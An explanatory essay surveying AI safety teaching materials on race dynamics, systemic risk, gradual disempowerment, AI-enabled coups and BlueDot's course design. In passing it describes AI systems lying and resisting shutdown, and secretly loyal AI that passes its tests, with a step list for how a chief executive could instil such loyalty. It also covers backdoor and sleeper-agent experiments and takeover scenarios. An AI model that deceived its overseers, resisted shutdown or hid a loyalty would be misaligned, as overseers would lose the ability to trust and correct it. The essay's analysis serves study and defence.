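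An AI race can also lead to misaligned AI, because the systems that win may lie to people and resist shutdown. Hendrycks therefore treats the two risks as linked, not as competing predictions. A race can also make companies spend less on information security, so that thieves or terrorists get hold of a dangerous model. But he thinks failure to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". He gives no probabilities to support this, and some of the catastrophes he has in mind would still end with AI in charge.

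### Two firms and a human check

The book uses game theory to explain races in its chapter on collective action problems, where sensible individual choices add up to a result nobody wants. The chapter's basic model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also applies to a decision about human oversight.

Suppose two companies sell AI that decides insurance claims, and both employ people to check the decisions. If both keep their checkers, each earns $3 million a year. If only one dismisses them, it can offer lower prices and faster decisions, so it earns $4 million while its rival loses $2 million. If both dismiss them, they share the customers as before, pass their savings on in lower prices and pay for the mistakes nobody caught. Each then earns $1 million. (The figures are only illustrative.)

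| Profit in $ million | B keeps checkers | B cuts checkers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps checkers** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A cuts checkers** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Company A earns more by cutting, whatever B does. If B keeps its checkers, A earns 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and loses 2 by keeping. B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had kept their checkers. Neither can earn more by changing its decision alone. More generally, call the profit *a* if both keep their checkers, *b* for a company that keeps them alone, *c* for one that cuts alone, and *d* if both cut. Cutting is always the better choice when *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*. If *a* > *d* as well, both companies earn less than they would have if both had kept their checkers.

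A regulator can change the game with a fine for cutting checkers, but the effect depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of 2, a company that cuts its checkers while its rival keeps them earns 2, which is less than it would earn by keeping them. If the rival cuts, though, the company loses 1 by cutting and 2 by keeping. It is therefore stable for both companies to keep their checkers or for both to cut them, and which outcome they reach depends on whether they trust each other. Hendrycks gets the same result when he adds a three-year punishment for betrayal to the original story about prisoners. With a fine of 4, a company does better to keep its checkers whatever its rival does.

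Real companies compete for years, so they can punish each other for cutting corners. Hendrycks shows that this can support cooperation, but it fails if both sides know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both cut corners in it. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Companies that expect the first very capable AI to settle the competition for good would have reason to act as if they were already in the last round.

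Hendrycks also uses a model in which two companies compete for a prize by accepting some risk of catastrophe. The company that accepts more risk wins unless the catastrophe happens, but both face that risk. If the catastrophe would be as bad as the prize is good, the model predicts that they will accept a risk of up to 33%. He calls this a toy model, and the figure depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is assumed to be. By the same arithmetic, companies that thought it ten times as bad would stop at about 3%. But real companies may misjudge the danger, and those that underestimate it are the most likely to stay in the race.

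When many companies compete, one company's restraint makes almost no difference to the total risk. Hendrycks compares this to a Californian forest whose trees average more than 350 feet. If they were all 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight with far less growth, but a tree that stayed short alone would end up in the shade. In the same way, companies could automate one job after another until people could no longer steer the economy. Letting AI manage the problem wouldn't solve it, he argues, because AI representatives would inherit the incentives of the companies they worked for. He favors laws, social norms and visible commitments, such as strict domestic regulation that encourages other countries to follow.

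This depends on the payoffs. If customers care about wrongly refused claims, or insurers charge more to cover an unchecked system, a company may lose money by dismissing its checkers even when its rival keeps them. Game theory explains why well-meaning people might remove a safeguard they all value, but someone still has to show that a particular market works that way.

The chapter on collective action is the longest in the book. It runs to 84 pages, compared with 61 for the chapter on making single AI systems safe. Only about eight of the 84 pages deal directly with AI races. The rest cover general theories of cooperation, conflict and evolution, and the possibility that AI systems might extort people or each other. Participants who read the whole chapter would get a thorough explanation of why competition can defeat good intentions, but much less on how that would happen with AI.

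### Systemic risk in the Atlas

In the web edition of Hendrycks's book, *Systemic Safety* is about using AI research to defend against dangers such as cyberattacks and pandemics, while the French textbook uses "systemic" in a sense much closer to structural risk.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It suggests monitored access and defensive technology against misuse, technical research against misalignment, and governance and safety culture against systemic risks. Its chapter *Risks* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) describes systemic risks as problems that arise from incentives across politics, society and the economy, "where no single entity is liable".

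CeSIA's *Systemic Risks* gives the main account, using the financial crisis of 2008 as its model. The decisions of many institutions together threatened the whole system, though no single bank caused the crisis. Self-reinforcing adoption of AI could have a similar effect. Companies that don't automate become uncompetitive, people who don't use AI fall behind, and states that don't adopt it lose influence. Each change makes the next one more attractive and the previous one harder to reverse. Changes also spread, since economic power affects politics, politics affects culture, and culture affects what people buy.

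CeSIA compares the eventual dependence to a modern economy's dependence on computers. The comparison shows how hard it can be to go back, but people already depend on computers and still make most of the important decisions. Dependence becomes a loss of control only if machines also take over the decisions or people lose the ability to correct them. The Atlas covers that last possibility in three sentences on enfeeblement, which describe people delegating increasingly important tasks to machines until they can no longer govern themselves and, like Hendrycks, mention the film *WALL-E*.

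In its passage on power concentration, CeSIA warns that safety rules could centralise control. To stop anyone building dangerous AI, regulators might give a few companies or state bodies control of data centres, computing power and large datasets, and these organisations could then use AI to suppress dissent and spread propaganda. The concern also applies to the non-proliferation measures in BlueDot's 2023 governance course. Restrictions could still be worthwhile if they came with limits on the people who enforce them, but CeSIA doesn't discuss in this passage what those limits might be.

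Much of this material comes from Hendrycks. CeSIA's passages on persuasion, value lock-in and power concentration repeat whole sentences of his, often with a citation. Finding the same concern in both textbooks is therefore weak evidence that their authors reached it independently.

### The production web, with or without agents

The Atlas also retells the production web, which Critch had described in 2021 and later included in a paper with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In CeSIA's outline, the story goes as follows:

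1. AI systems come to run much of the economy and work far faster than people.
2. Only the fastest companies survive, so a company that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.
3. People hand over control step by step, and agree to it because their lives improve.
4. The automated economy pursues measures that only roughly track human wellbeing and ignores much of the damage it does.
5. It uses up resources that people need and machines don't, including oxygen, until humans can no longer live on Earth.
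6. Nobody can switch it off, because people depend on it for their supplies.

CeSIA calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means that the process can run with or without AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves to reach a goal), because the pressure comes from competition between companies. Replacing one company or its software wouldn't stop the process, since another would take its place.

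The production web story resembles Part I of Christiano's post but puts more weight on competition. In Hendrycks's story of an economy without people, companies also automate to keep up with each other, but the AI systems eventually become deceptive and self-preserving. The production web doesn't need them to, which makes it a clearer example of structural risk. The economy as a whole still pursues the wrong goal, but engineers could test every system in it without finding a fault.

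The Atlas nevertheless says that AI agents would make the story more plausible. It cites an essay arguing that agents will be more intelligent and economically competitive than AI that only advises people. If so, companies that compete on speed will choose agents, and the process will probably involve them even though it could run without them. That weakens the contrast with misalignment, because agents with unintended goals might appear along the way, and a real collapse could have both causes.

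The least convincing step is from an economy people can't follow to one that consumes their oxygen. Governments would presumably notice and try to intervene long before then, and the outline doesn't say why all of them would fail. Competition between states could explain part of it, as could officials' dependence on AI.

### The share of the chapter, and the revision after January 2025

The chapter on risks lists 122 minutes of core reading. The section on systemic risks has about 3,400 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, or 12% of the total. The passage on power concentration takes about a minute. Roughly half of the section concerns structural risk in the strict sense, and the rest includes biased language models, the loss of privacy and sudden jumps in a single model's abilities.

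These figures leave out most of what the Atlas says about competition, because it covers race dynamics in a different section. CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers* treats a race in which developers skimp on safety as making every kind of risk worse, along with accidents and indifference. The passage adds about two minutes of reading and draws on Dafoe, who worries that competitors may sacrifice anything they value for an advantage. For example, employers can currently treat their staff only so badly, because miserable people often work less well. Automation could remove that limit. Dafoe accepts that competitors might agree on restraints, but thinks a stable agreement could be very hard to reach in a world with many powers. Hendrycks makes the same race one of his four main sources of catastrophe, so the two books' percentages measure different things.

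Most of the Atlas's later chapters return to individual AI systems. Six chapters follow the overviews of capabilities, risks and strategies. One is about governance, and the other five cover testing, specifying goals, unintended goals, supervision and looking inside models.

The systemic section changed after the first of the 2025 papers came out. The chapter's front page dates its last update to 20 November 2024, but the section's introduction cites *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues), a paper from January 2025. All five of the section's citations of the paper are in the introduction, rather than in the nine subsections that follow. The introduction also lists economic systems, democratic systems, infrastructure and social systems as the topics to come, but the subsections have quite different headings, such as "Emergence" and "Privacy Loss". The authors seem to have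 added a new opening, which takes about three minutes to read, to older text. That opening covers both self-reinforcing adoption and the feedback between the economy, politics and culture.

The new opening also cites *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 papers that identifies 13 categories of systemic risk. The review follows EU law in counting any threat large enough to affect a whole society or economy, including loss of control. The Atlas instead defines systemic risk as risk with no single culprit, so a takeover by one misaligned AI would count under the review's definition but not under the Atlas's.

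The project has since expanded from a book to include courses, guides and videos, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last changed in July 2026. The revised section on systemic risks does not cover people who might plan a coup.

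## The 2025 papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

Three texts published between January and April 2025 gave course designers readings on how people could lose power without a misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence that nobody intends, in a January paper that the Atlas later cited. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine (2025), compares an economy run by AI to a state that depends on oil revenue. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately.

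All three texts start from the observation that governments and companies have had to treat ordinary people tolerably well because they needed them to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and that AI could end that need. Their arguments rest on economic models, history and imagined scenarios rather than original experiments, so their conclusions depend heavily on how well the comparisons fit AI. Courses soon adopted the texts. BlueDot Impact, for example, included Drago and Laine's essays in its audio feed of course readings.

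### Why economies, cultures and states have served people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in an unusually broad sense, to mean how far any system satisfies what people want. A market or a government can therefore be misaligned even if all the AI in it follows instructions. People keep such systems aligned partly through deliberate acts like voting, striking and boycotting. But the systems also depend on human labour and thought, so a government or industry that ruins its people eventually fails. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

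In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and because someone finds it worthwhile to employ the buyers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do that part too, workers may have no better job to move to. People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers over what the economy produces.

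Companies would have reasons to replace workers with AI besides the pressure to keep up with competitors. They can copy a trained AI system but not an experienced employee, and labour law and payroll taxes apply to people but hardly at all to AI. The expectation of automation also speeds it up, because people stop training for work they think machines will soon do.

The effect on wages depends on whether some tasks still require people. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse even before machines can do everything. Drago and Laine mention another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which the share drops sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover. The economic argument therefore depends on AI and robots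 eventually doing practically all work. If people keep even a few tasks that are essential to the economy, they keep some bargaining power.

People could lose their wages without becoming poor. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they live well on shares, welfare or a basic income while a growing part of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, expects relative disempowerment to come first. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he imagined people enjoying their luxury apartments, perhaps for a long time, until the machine economy has doubled so often that a basic resource such as land or power runs short. An acre that supports a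 few dozen people might by then support millions of artificial minds, and keeping it for the people could start to look selfish.

Wiblin suggested that owning the AI systems could protect people, because the profits would go to them and leave them richer and in a sense more powerful than before. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against people holding on to some small income forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. The aristocracy is also a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment, since by Duvenaud's own account the landowners ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms. But they lost their dominance to other humans, who wanted secure property rights for themselves.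 In a machine economy, there might be no such reason to respect property rights.

Someone could accept the forecast but deny that it is so terrible, since a world in which comfortable people no longer run things might be strange rather than bad. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if living standards didn't fall, humanity would lose the ability to use its resources for goals it had chosen. Duvenaud gave Wiblin a more practical answer: people who keep control can still decide later to create a very different future. Wiblin objected that a future without human control could still be good if some things are valuable regardless of what humans think, or if AI systems have preferences that count. Duvenaud thought this possible but a weird corner case. His argument for keeping control gives anyone who is unsure a good reason not to hand it over by accident, but it won't persuade people who are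 confident that the strange future would be better.

In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete and spread, much as living species do. Some, like recipes or money, spread because they help people, and others spread because they exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed people to pass them on, so a belief that badly damaged the community holding it tended to disappear along with that community. AI systems that write, recommend and pass material to each other would weaken this limit.

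The paper's early example of a pattern spreading through machines is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then slipped into the same character after a few lines of prompting. According to the paper, the actual harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

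States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and the paper cites research that traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that dependence. In an invented example, a government gets 80% of its income from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20% from companies, and employs 50,000 police officers. If half the workforce strikes, the government loses at least 40% of its income until they return. To break the strike by force, it needs thousands of officers to obey, many of whom have relatives among the strikers.

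Suppose instead that AI companies supply 90% of the government's income and ordinary people 10%, while cameras, drones and software do nearly all the policing. The same strike costs the government 5% of its income, and it doesn't need police officers to agree to carry out its orders. Elections still take place, but ministers rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean, and voters can't follow the reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime and better services, but it would also have little to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

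Wiblin saw a tension here, because people without jobs would have more time than ever to make trouble, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and thinks that is why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate civil disobedience while most people have to go to work, but perhaps not once 30% or 40% of them have their days free. A change in the tax base alone wouldn't make that crackdown possible, because a government that relied on human officers would struggle to suppress so many people for long. Much of the argument therefore depends on automating the police.

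### Why other institutions, and loyal AI, might not help

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would reliably correct each other's failures. If the economy stopped serving people, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money, and if the state went wrong, public opinion might correct it. But AI-run industries could use their money to sway both governments and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

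A rescue can also shift the weakness elsewhere. In the example, a basic income would keep the strikers fed, but they would depend on the government for money instead of paying it taxes, which would shift economic leverage from them to the government. Companies, ministries and the media would all face similar incentives to replace people with AI, so there might be no unaffected institution left to correct the others.

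Duvenaud adds that people who live on a fixed pot of basic income have reason to fear each other's political influence. Today someone can usually earn more without making his neighbour poorer. If both depend on the same pot, whoever persuades the government that his way of life deserves support gets money at the other's expense. Duvenaud accepts that citizens might instead unite to demand a larger pot.

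For these reasons, aligning each AI system with its user may not be enough to keep people as a group from losing influence. Suppose every company has an AI that serves it faithfully, and every citizen has a loyal AI adviser. The company's system recommends replacing staff, which is sensible if competitors have already done so. The citizen's adviser can help her retrain, argue with the tax office or choose a candidate, but it can't make anyone need her work.

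Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with a faster economy. Loyal AI of this kind might also relieve the competitive pressure itself, if millions of delegates could negotiate agreements that companies and states would keep. Drago and Laine see some chance of this, but they expect AI to replace labour before the technology and institutions for such agreements are ready. If they have the order wrong, loyal AI is worth much more than they think. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud adds that aligning AI to humanity may become unpopular.

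Foresight doesn't remove the incentives behind all this. That weakens another common objection, that people would see it coming, especially with help from advanced AI, and stop it. In the game with two insurance companies, both know what will happen if they dismiss their checkers, and they do it anyway. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own remedies. Limits on what AI may own or decide would sacrifice some economic value, and the more they sacrificed, the harder companies would try to get round them. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that AI will never take voters' jobs and then find no workable way to keep the promise.

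Early foresight could still matter a great deal. Voters can demand a fine or a treaty while governments still need them, and Duvenaud wants better forecasting and coordination in place before that period ends. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, points out that several accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who saw the danger early enough might interrupt that progress.

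Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They also propose limits on AI's influence, faster and more representative democratic processes, and basic research on how to align a whole society of people and machines. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps and say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly places much of the work after AI is already in wide use, in managing its place in society and making sure people can meet their needs.

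Opinions on how likely such an outcome is vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, on top of other risks from AI. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, though his figure isn't limited to gradual disempowerment. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. But he calls this a tail risk, meaning unlikely but extreme, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Critch's and Duvenaud's percentages are personal judgements, and the economic models described above can't confirm them because those models concern wages, not political control.

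### The comparison with oil states

Some countries already get much of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil states are the usual example. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought briefly mention the comparison with these countries, while Drago and Laine base their whole argument on it.

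In their account, governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Schools illustrate the financial reason. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each dollar a government spends on schooling raises a pupil's lifetime wages by $4, and the government taxes wages at 30%. It gets back $1.20 and makes a profit. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $1 to wages, it gets back 30 cents. The government no longer gains financially, though it may still pay for schools because voters want them or because it thinks children deserve them.

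Drago and Laine expect automation to start in large offices. Companies would first hire fewer junior staff, then lay people off from the bottom upwards, until a few boards replaced even the chief executive. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and their business customers. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a rise in the corporate share towards those oil figures as a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

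Oil money alone doesn't determine how well people live. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push autocrats into paying for welfare. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty.

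Drago and Laine don't expect autocracies with advanced AI to follow Oman's example. They argue that rulers who buy off their people can return to repression later, and that with AI they could spot nearly every serious threat and use drones against an uprising. This argument is plausible, but it has more to do with automated policing than with where the state gets its money.

Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It ranks second in the world on the UN's Human Development Index, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom they cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies avoided this damage. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, was a democracy long before it had AI, so this finding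 gives some hope.

Drago and Laine reply that few states are as well run as Norway. A stronger reason for caution is that Norway has always needed its people. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff its offices, police and army. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, but it can't show what happens once a state no longer needs its people.

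Other differences between oil and AI mostly make the outlook worse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare people for other work, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do. Extracting oil also takes workers, whereas AI and robots could eventually run everything. Oil states have foreign customers, but an automated economy might lack buyers if most people had no wages. Drago and Laine argue that states, companies and very rich people would still trade with each other to pursue their own goals, such as territory, security or a colony on Mars.

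They also argue against the hope that AI will create so much wealth that none of this matters. They argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit, and that geopolitical tension has risen sharply in the richest period in history. A model by MacInnes and colleagues supports the point about rivalry. In the model, new technology makes new kinds of society possible, but only those that can compete with other states survive. If the most competitive kind treats people worse, every state comes under pressure to copy it. For example, bronze was scarce, so it equipped a small warrior elite who dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell.

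Drago and Laine favour AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them and, later, AI that answers to individual users. They would combine this with stronger democratic institutions and with defences against disasters such as engineered pandemics, which might otherwise give governments a reason to centralise AI. *The Intelligence Curse* mentions extinction as the absolute worst case, but a forum reader complained that it seemed to avoid the risk. One of the authors replied that they were writing mainly for people outside that forum. This author thought the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction was enough to justify work on alignment and defence.

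### How a small group could seize a state

Forethought's report is about who could exploit a state's independence from its people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Plotters don't need a whole army if the rest of the armed forces stay out of it. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A leader with a modest number of completely obedient machines might therefore be able to manage without most human soldiers.

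"AI-Enabled Coups" is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks like weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025. It estimates that by 2030 one company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as capable as a person. The report expects the largest company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates of what a human brain uses vary widely, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the first figure by each of the other two gives 10¹⁰ and 10⁶ copies. The calculation assumes that AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, though the report says AI will probably get more.

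AI that openly obeys one leader has what the report calls a singular loyalty. Today a leader needs people to carry out an illegal order, and they can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, two senior US justice officials left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official then dismissed the prosecutor, so refusal doesn't always stop an order, but it can make the abuse public and damaging to the leader.

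A leader may want obedient AI without planning a coup. Heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces, and can reasonably ask that military robots follow their orders. If war seemed close, officials might deploy the robots before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to illegal orders. That is hard to decide even without the pressure of war, because in a constitutional crisis courts and ministers may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot may receive only the president's account of events.

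A secret loyalty is harder to guard against. AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a human spy. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is best placed to create one, in roughly these steps:

1. The chief executive replaces human researchers with AI that openly obeys him.
2. He tells it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him.
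3. That generation designs its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces and ministries test the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them.
5. The systems follow his orders when he decides to seize power.

A secret loyalty resembles the worry that AI might only pretend to be aligned during training, except that a person deliberately trains in the deception. Forethought points to a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. But it says a secret loyalty would have to do more, guiding an AI system flexibly in situations its creator hadn't foreseen. In April 2025, Forethought considered the deception people could train into AI still basic and easy to discover.

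The report cites an experiment on detection by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. This is encouraging as long as auditors get that access. They would be in a weaker position against a company whose AI was much better than theirs and had helped to hide the evidence.

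Exclusive access to powerful AI could also help plotters. Rising costs or a government takeover might leave only one or two leading developers, and AI that speeds up AI research could widen their lead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates this research, better software alone will match three years of earlier progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Competition could instead increase, because more organisations have been training advanced models and latecomers can sometimes catch up cheaply, but Forethought finds these reasons weaker.

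Access could also narrow inside a company. Safety rules may keep the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees, while a chief executive or president insists on an exemption.

| Route to power | What happens | Rule Forethought proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader even when the order is illegal | No single person can direct enough military AI for a coup |
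| Secret loyalty | Military AI passes its tests but serves someone outside the chain of command | Several independent AI projects contribute to military AI, and AI refuses to help insert secret loyalties |
| Hacking | Someone with far better hacking tools disables or captures many military systems at once | Defenders use the best tools first to secure vital systems |
| Secret arms build-up | AI designs and makes weapons without human workers who might raise the alarm | Several government bodies oversee weapons development |
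| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | AI helps a leader with propaganda, surveillance and selective prosecutions | Government AI serves no party, and several parties oversee it |

In the imaginary country with automated police, a coup might begin when the president insists that the police system give priority to his instructions and the supplier agrees to include only minimal legal checks. He later loses an election, calls the result fraudulent and orders the system to close parliament. Judges rule against him but have no officers to send, and a strike by half the workforce costs the state only 5% of its income. In the gradual version, he might have accepted defeat and handed power to a successor who faced the same incentives. Citizens would still have lost most of their influence, without anyone breaking the law.

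Forethought's rules could make the coup much harder, for example if the police system came from several suppliers and needed approval from more than one senior official before using force. They would do little about gradual disempowerment, since AI companies would still provide 90% of the government's income. Forethought also lists such independence from taxpayers among the conditions that make coups more likely, because a government with less reason to keep its citizens prosperous leaves them less able to resist.

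Developers could write the rules into model specs, the documents that describe how they want their AI to behave, and into contracts with governments. Forethought recommends enforcing the rules by training AI to refuse to help with coups, keeping and reviewing logs of how people use it, and giving outside auditors access to training data. Security would have to hold even against a company's most senior executives. Developers could split the work between teams and have several people review all the code. They could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others could tell if anyone had changed it.

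Transparency and shared access are meant to stop one group from getting too far ahead. Forethought proposes that companies tell legislators, auditors and many of their own employees what their AI can do, including AI they use only internally. It also proposes sharing strategic advice widely but keeping military abilities under the supervision of several government bodies.

The most obvious objection is that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this could happen but thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. A government also can't change its contract with an AI company on its own, and other powerful people would have reason to defend rules that protect them too. These replies are fairly convincing for a chief executive who is gradually tempted to seize power, but weaker for a president who already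 controls the legislature and can rewrite the law. Some safeguards would also slow developers down, so competition could weaken them as it does other kinds of oversight.

Coup plotters would also have to worry about AI that only pretends to be loyal. A commenter on Forethought's forum post points out that the plotters couldn't easily use other people to keep such an AI under control. A leader who believed this would have a selfish reason not to attempt a coup.

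## BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, 2025 to spring 2026

BlueDot Impact taught gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups in AGI Strategy, the course it launched in autumn 2025. By spring 2026, participants could choose to spend 50 minutes on power concentration or 85 minutes on gradual disempowerment, but they could also finish the course without choosing either.

### Why BlueDot rebuilt its courses

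BlueDot Impact traces its course redesign to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The model's results in coding and mathematics surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff concluded that progress wasn't going to slow down and that their courses on alignment, governance and biosecurity "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming".

They then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and read published strategies. They asked how soon AI would pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep under control, how fast dangerous abilities would spread, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts disagreed about remedies: those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over who trains and deploys AI, while those most worried about concentrated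 power wanted decentralised training and a more resilient society.

The remedies for the two fears therefore conflict, and a course that teaches only one of the fears makes its remedy look safer than it is. BlueDot's 2023 governance course, which emphasized non-proliferation, had this problem.

BlueDot settled on defence in depth, an approach from nuclear engineering and aviation in which several independent safeguards back each other up. Its plan had five layers:

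1. **Prevent** the training of dangerous models, for example through treaties and controls on computing power.
2. **Detect** dangerous abilities by testing models and looking inside them.
3. **Constrain** what dangerous systems can do, through alignment, control techniques and protection against misuse.
4. **Withstand** attacks that get through, with better biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis response.
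5. **Adapt and thrive**, which covers economic reform, new forms of government and "redefining human purpose (no biggie)".

Gradual disempowerment fits best in the fifth layer, because it could happen even if the first four worked perfectly. Coups are harder to place. Testing and control techniques would help against secret loyalties, but a government that decides who may train AI could itself be the source of the danger.

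BlueDot said it was starting again because of the pace of AI progress. Its announcement cites neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Forethought, but it does mention *The Intelligence Curse*, because Luke Drago, who co-wrote it, had been BlueDot's governance specialist. BlueDot presented Drago and Adam Jones, who had moved to Anthropic, to job applicants as examples of where the role could lead. Drago had by then co-founded the company Workshop Labs, which BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* lists among the organisations working alongside BlueDot in its London office. How much he influenced the new course is unclear, though its designers probably already knew his essays.

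Applications for what was probably the first round of the course closed on 19 September 2025. The second round began on 27 October, according to BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1*. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (Saunter, 2025), an overview written for BlueDot, is dated 16 October, so BlueDot was still producing teaching material between the two dates. The first participants may therefore have had a different reading list from the one BlueDot used in early 2026.

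### Five shared readings and four options

AGI Strategy has five units. In the version from early 2026, participants started with the race to build AGI and the future they would like to see, then studied what drives AI progress. Unit 3, "Pathways to Harm", covered threats, and Unit 4 covered defences. In Unit 5 they planned what to do next.

Unit 3 opened with 55 minutes of reading for everyone. BlueDot Impact's *Map the threat landscape* lists five texts:

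- *Catastrophic AI Scenarios*
- *Reframing AGI Threat Models*
- *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky
- an article on fears of bioterrorism
- Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups

Karnofsky argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to defeat humanity. Whoever trained the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it, which might be enough if they worked together. Forethought's report starts from a similar calculation. The main difference is that its copies work for a chief executive or a president instead of working together against everyone. Participants who read both could see that an AI takeover and a human-led coup might depend on the same abundance of AI labour.

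Karnofsky's essay covers whether AI could defeat humanity, but not why it would try. He left that question to a sequel, which BlueDot didn't assign here, so the shared readings may have explained the motives of human plotters better than those of misaligned AI.

After 35 minutes on deciding which threats matter most, participants came to four options.

| Option | Minutes | Core reading |
|---|---|---|
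| Power concentration | 50 | The coup report again; a summary of *AI 2027* |
| Gradual disempowerment | 85 | *The Intelligence Curse*; BlueDot's summary of Kulveit and colleagues; *AI and Leviathan: Part I* |
| Catastrophic pandemics | 45 | Texts on engineered pandemics |
| Critical infrastructure collapse | 85 | Five texts on cyberattacks, the electricity grid, phishing and tests of AI's hacking ability |

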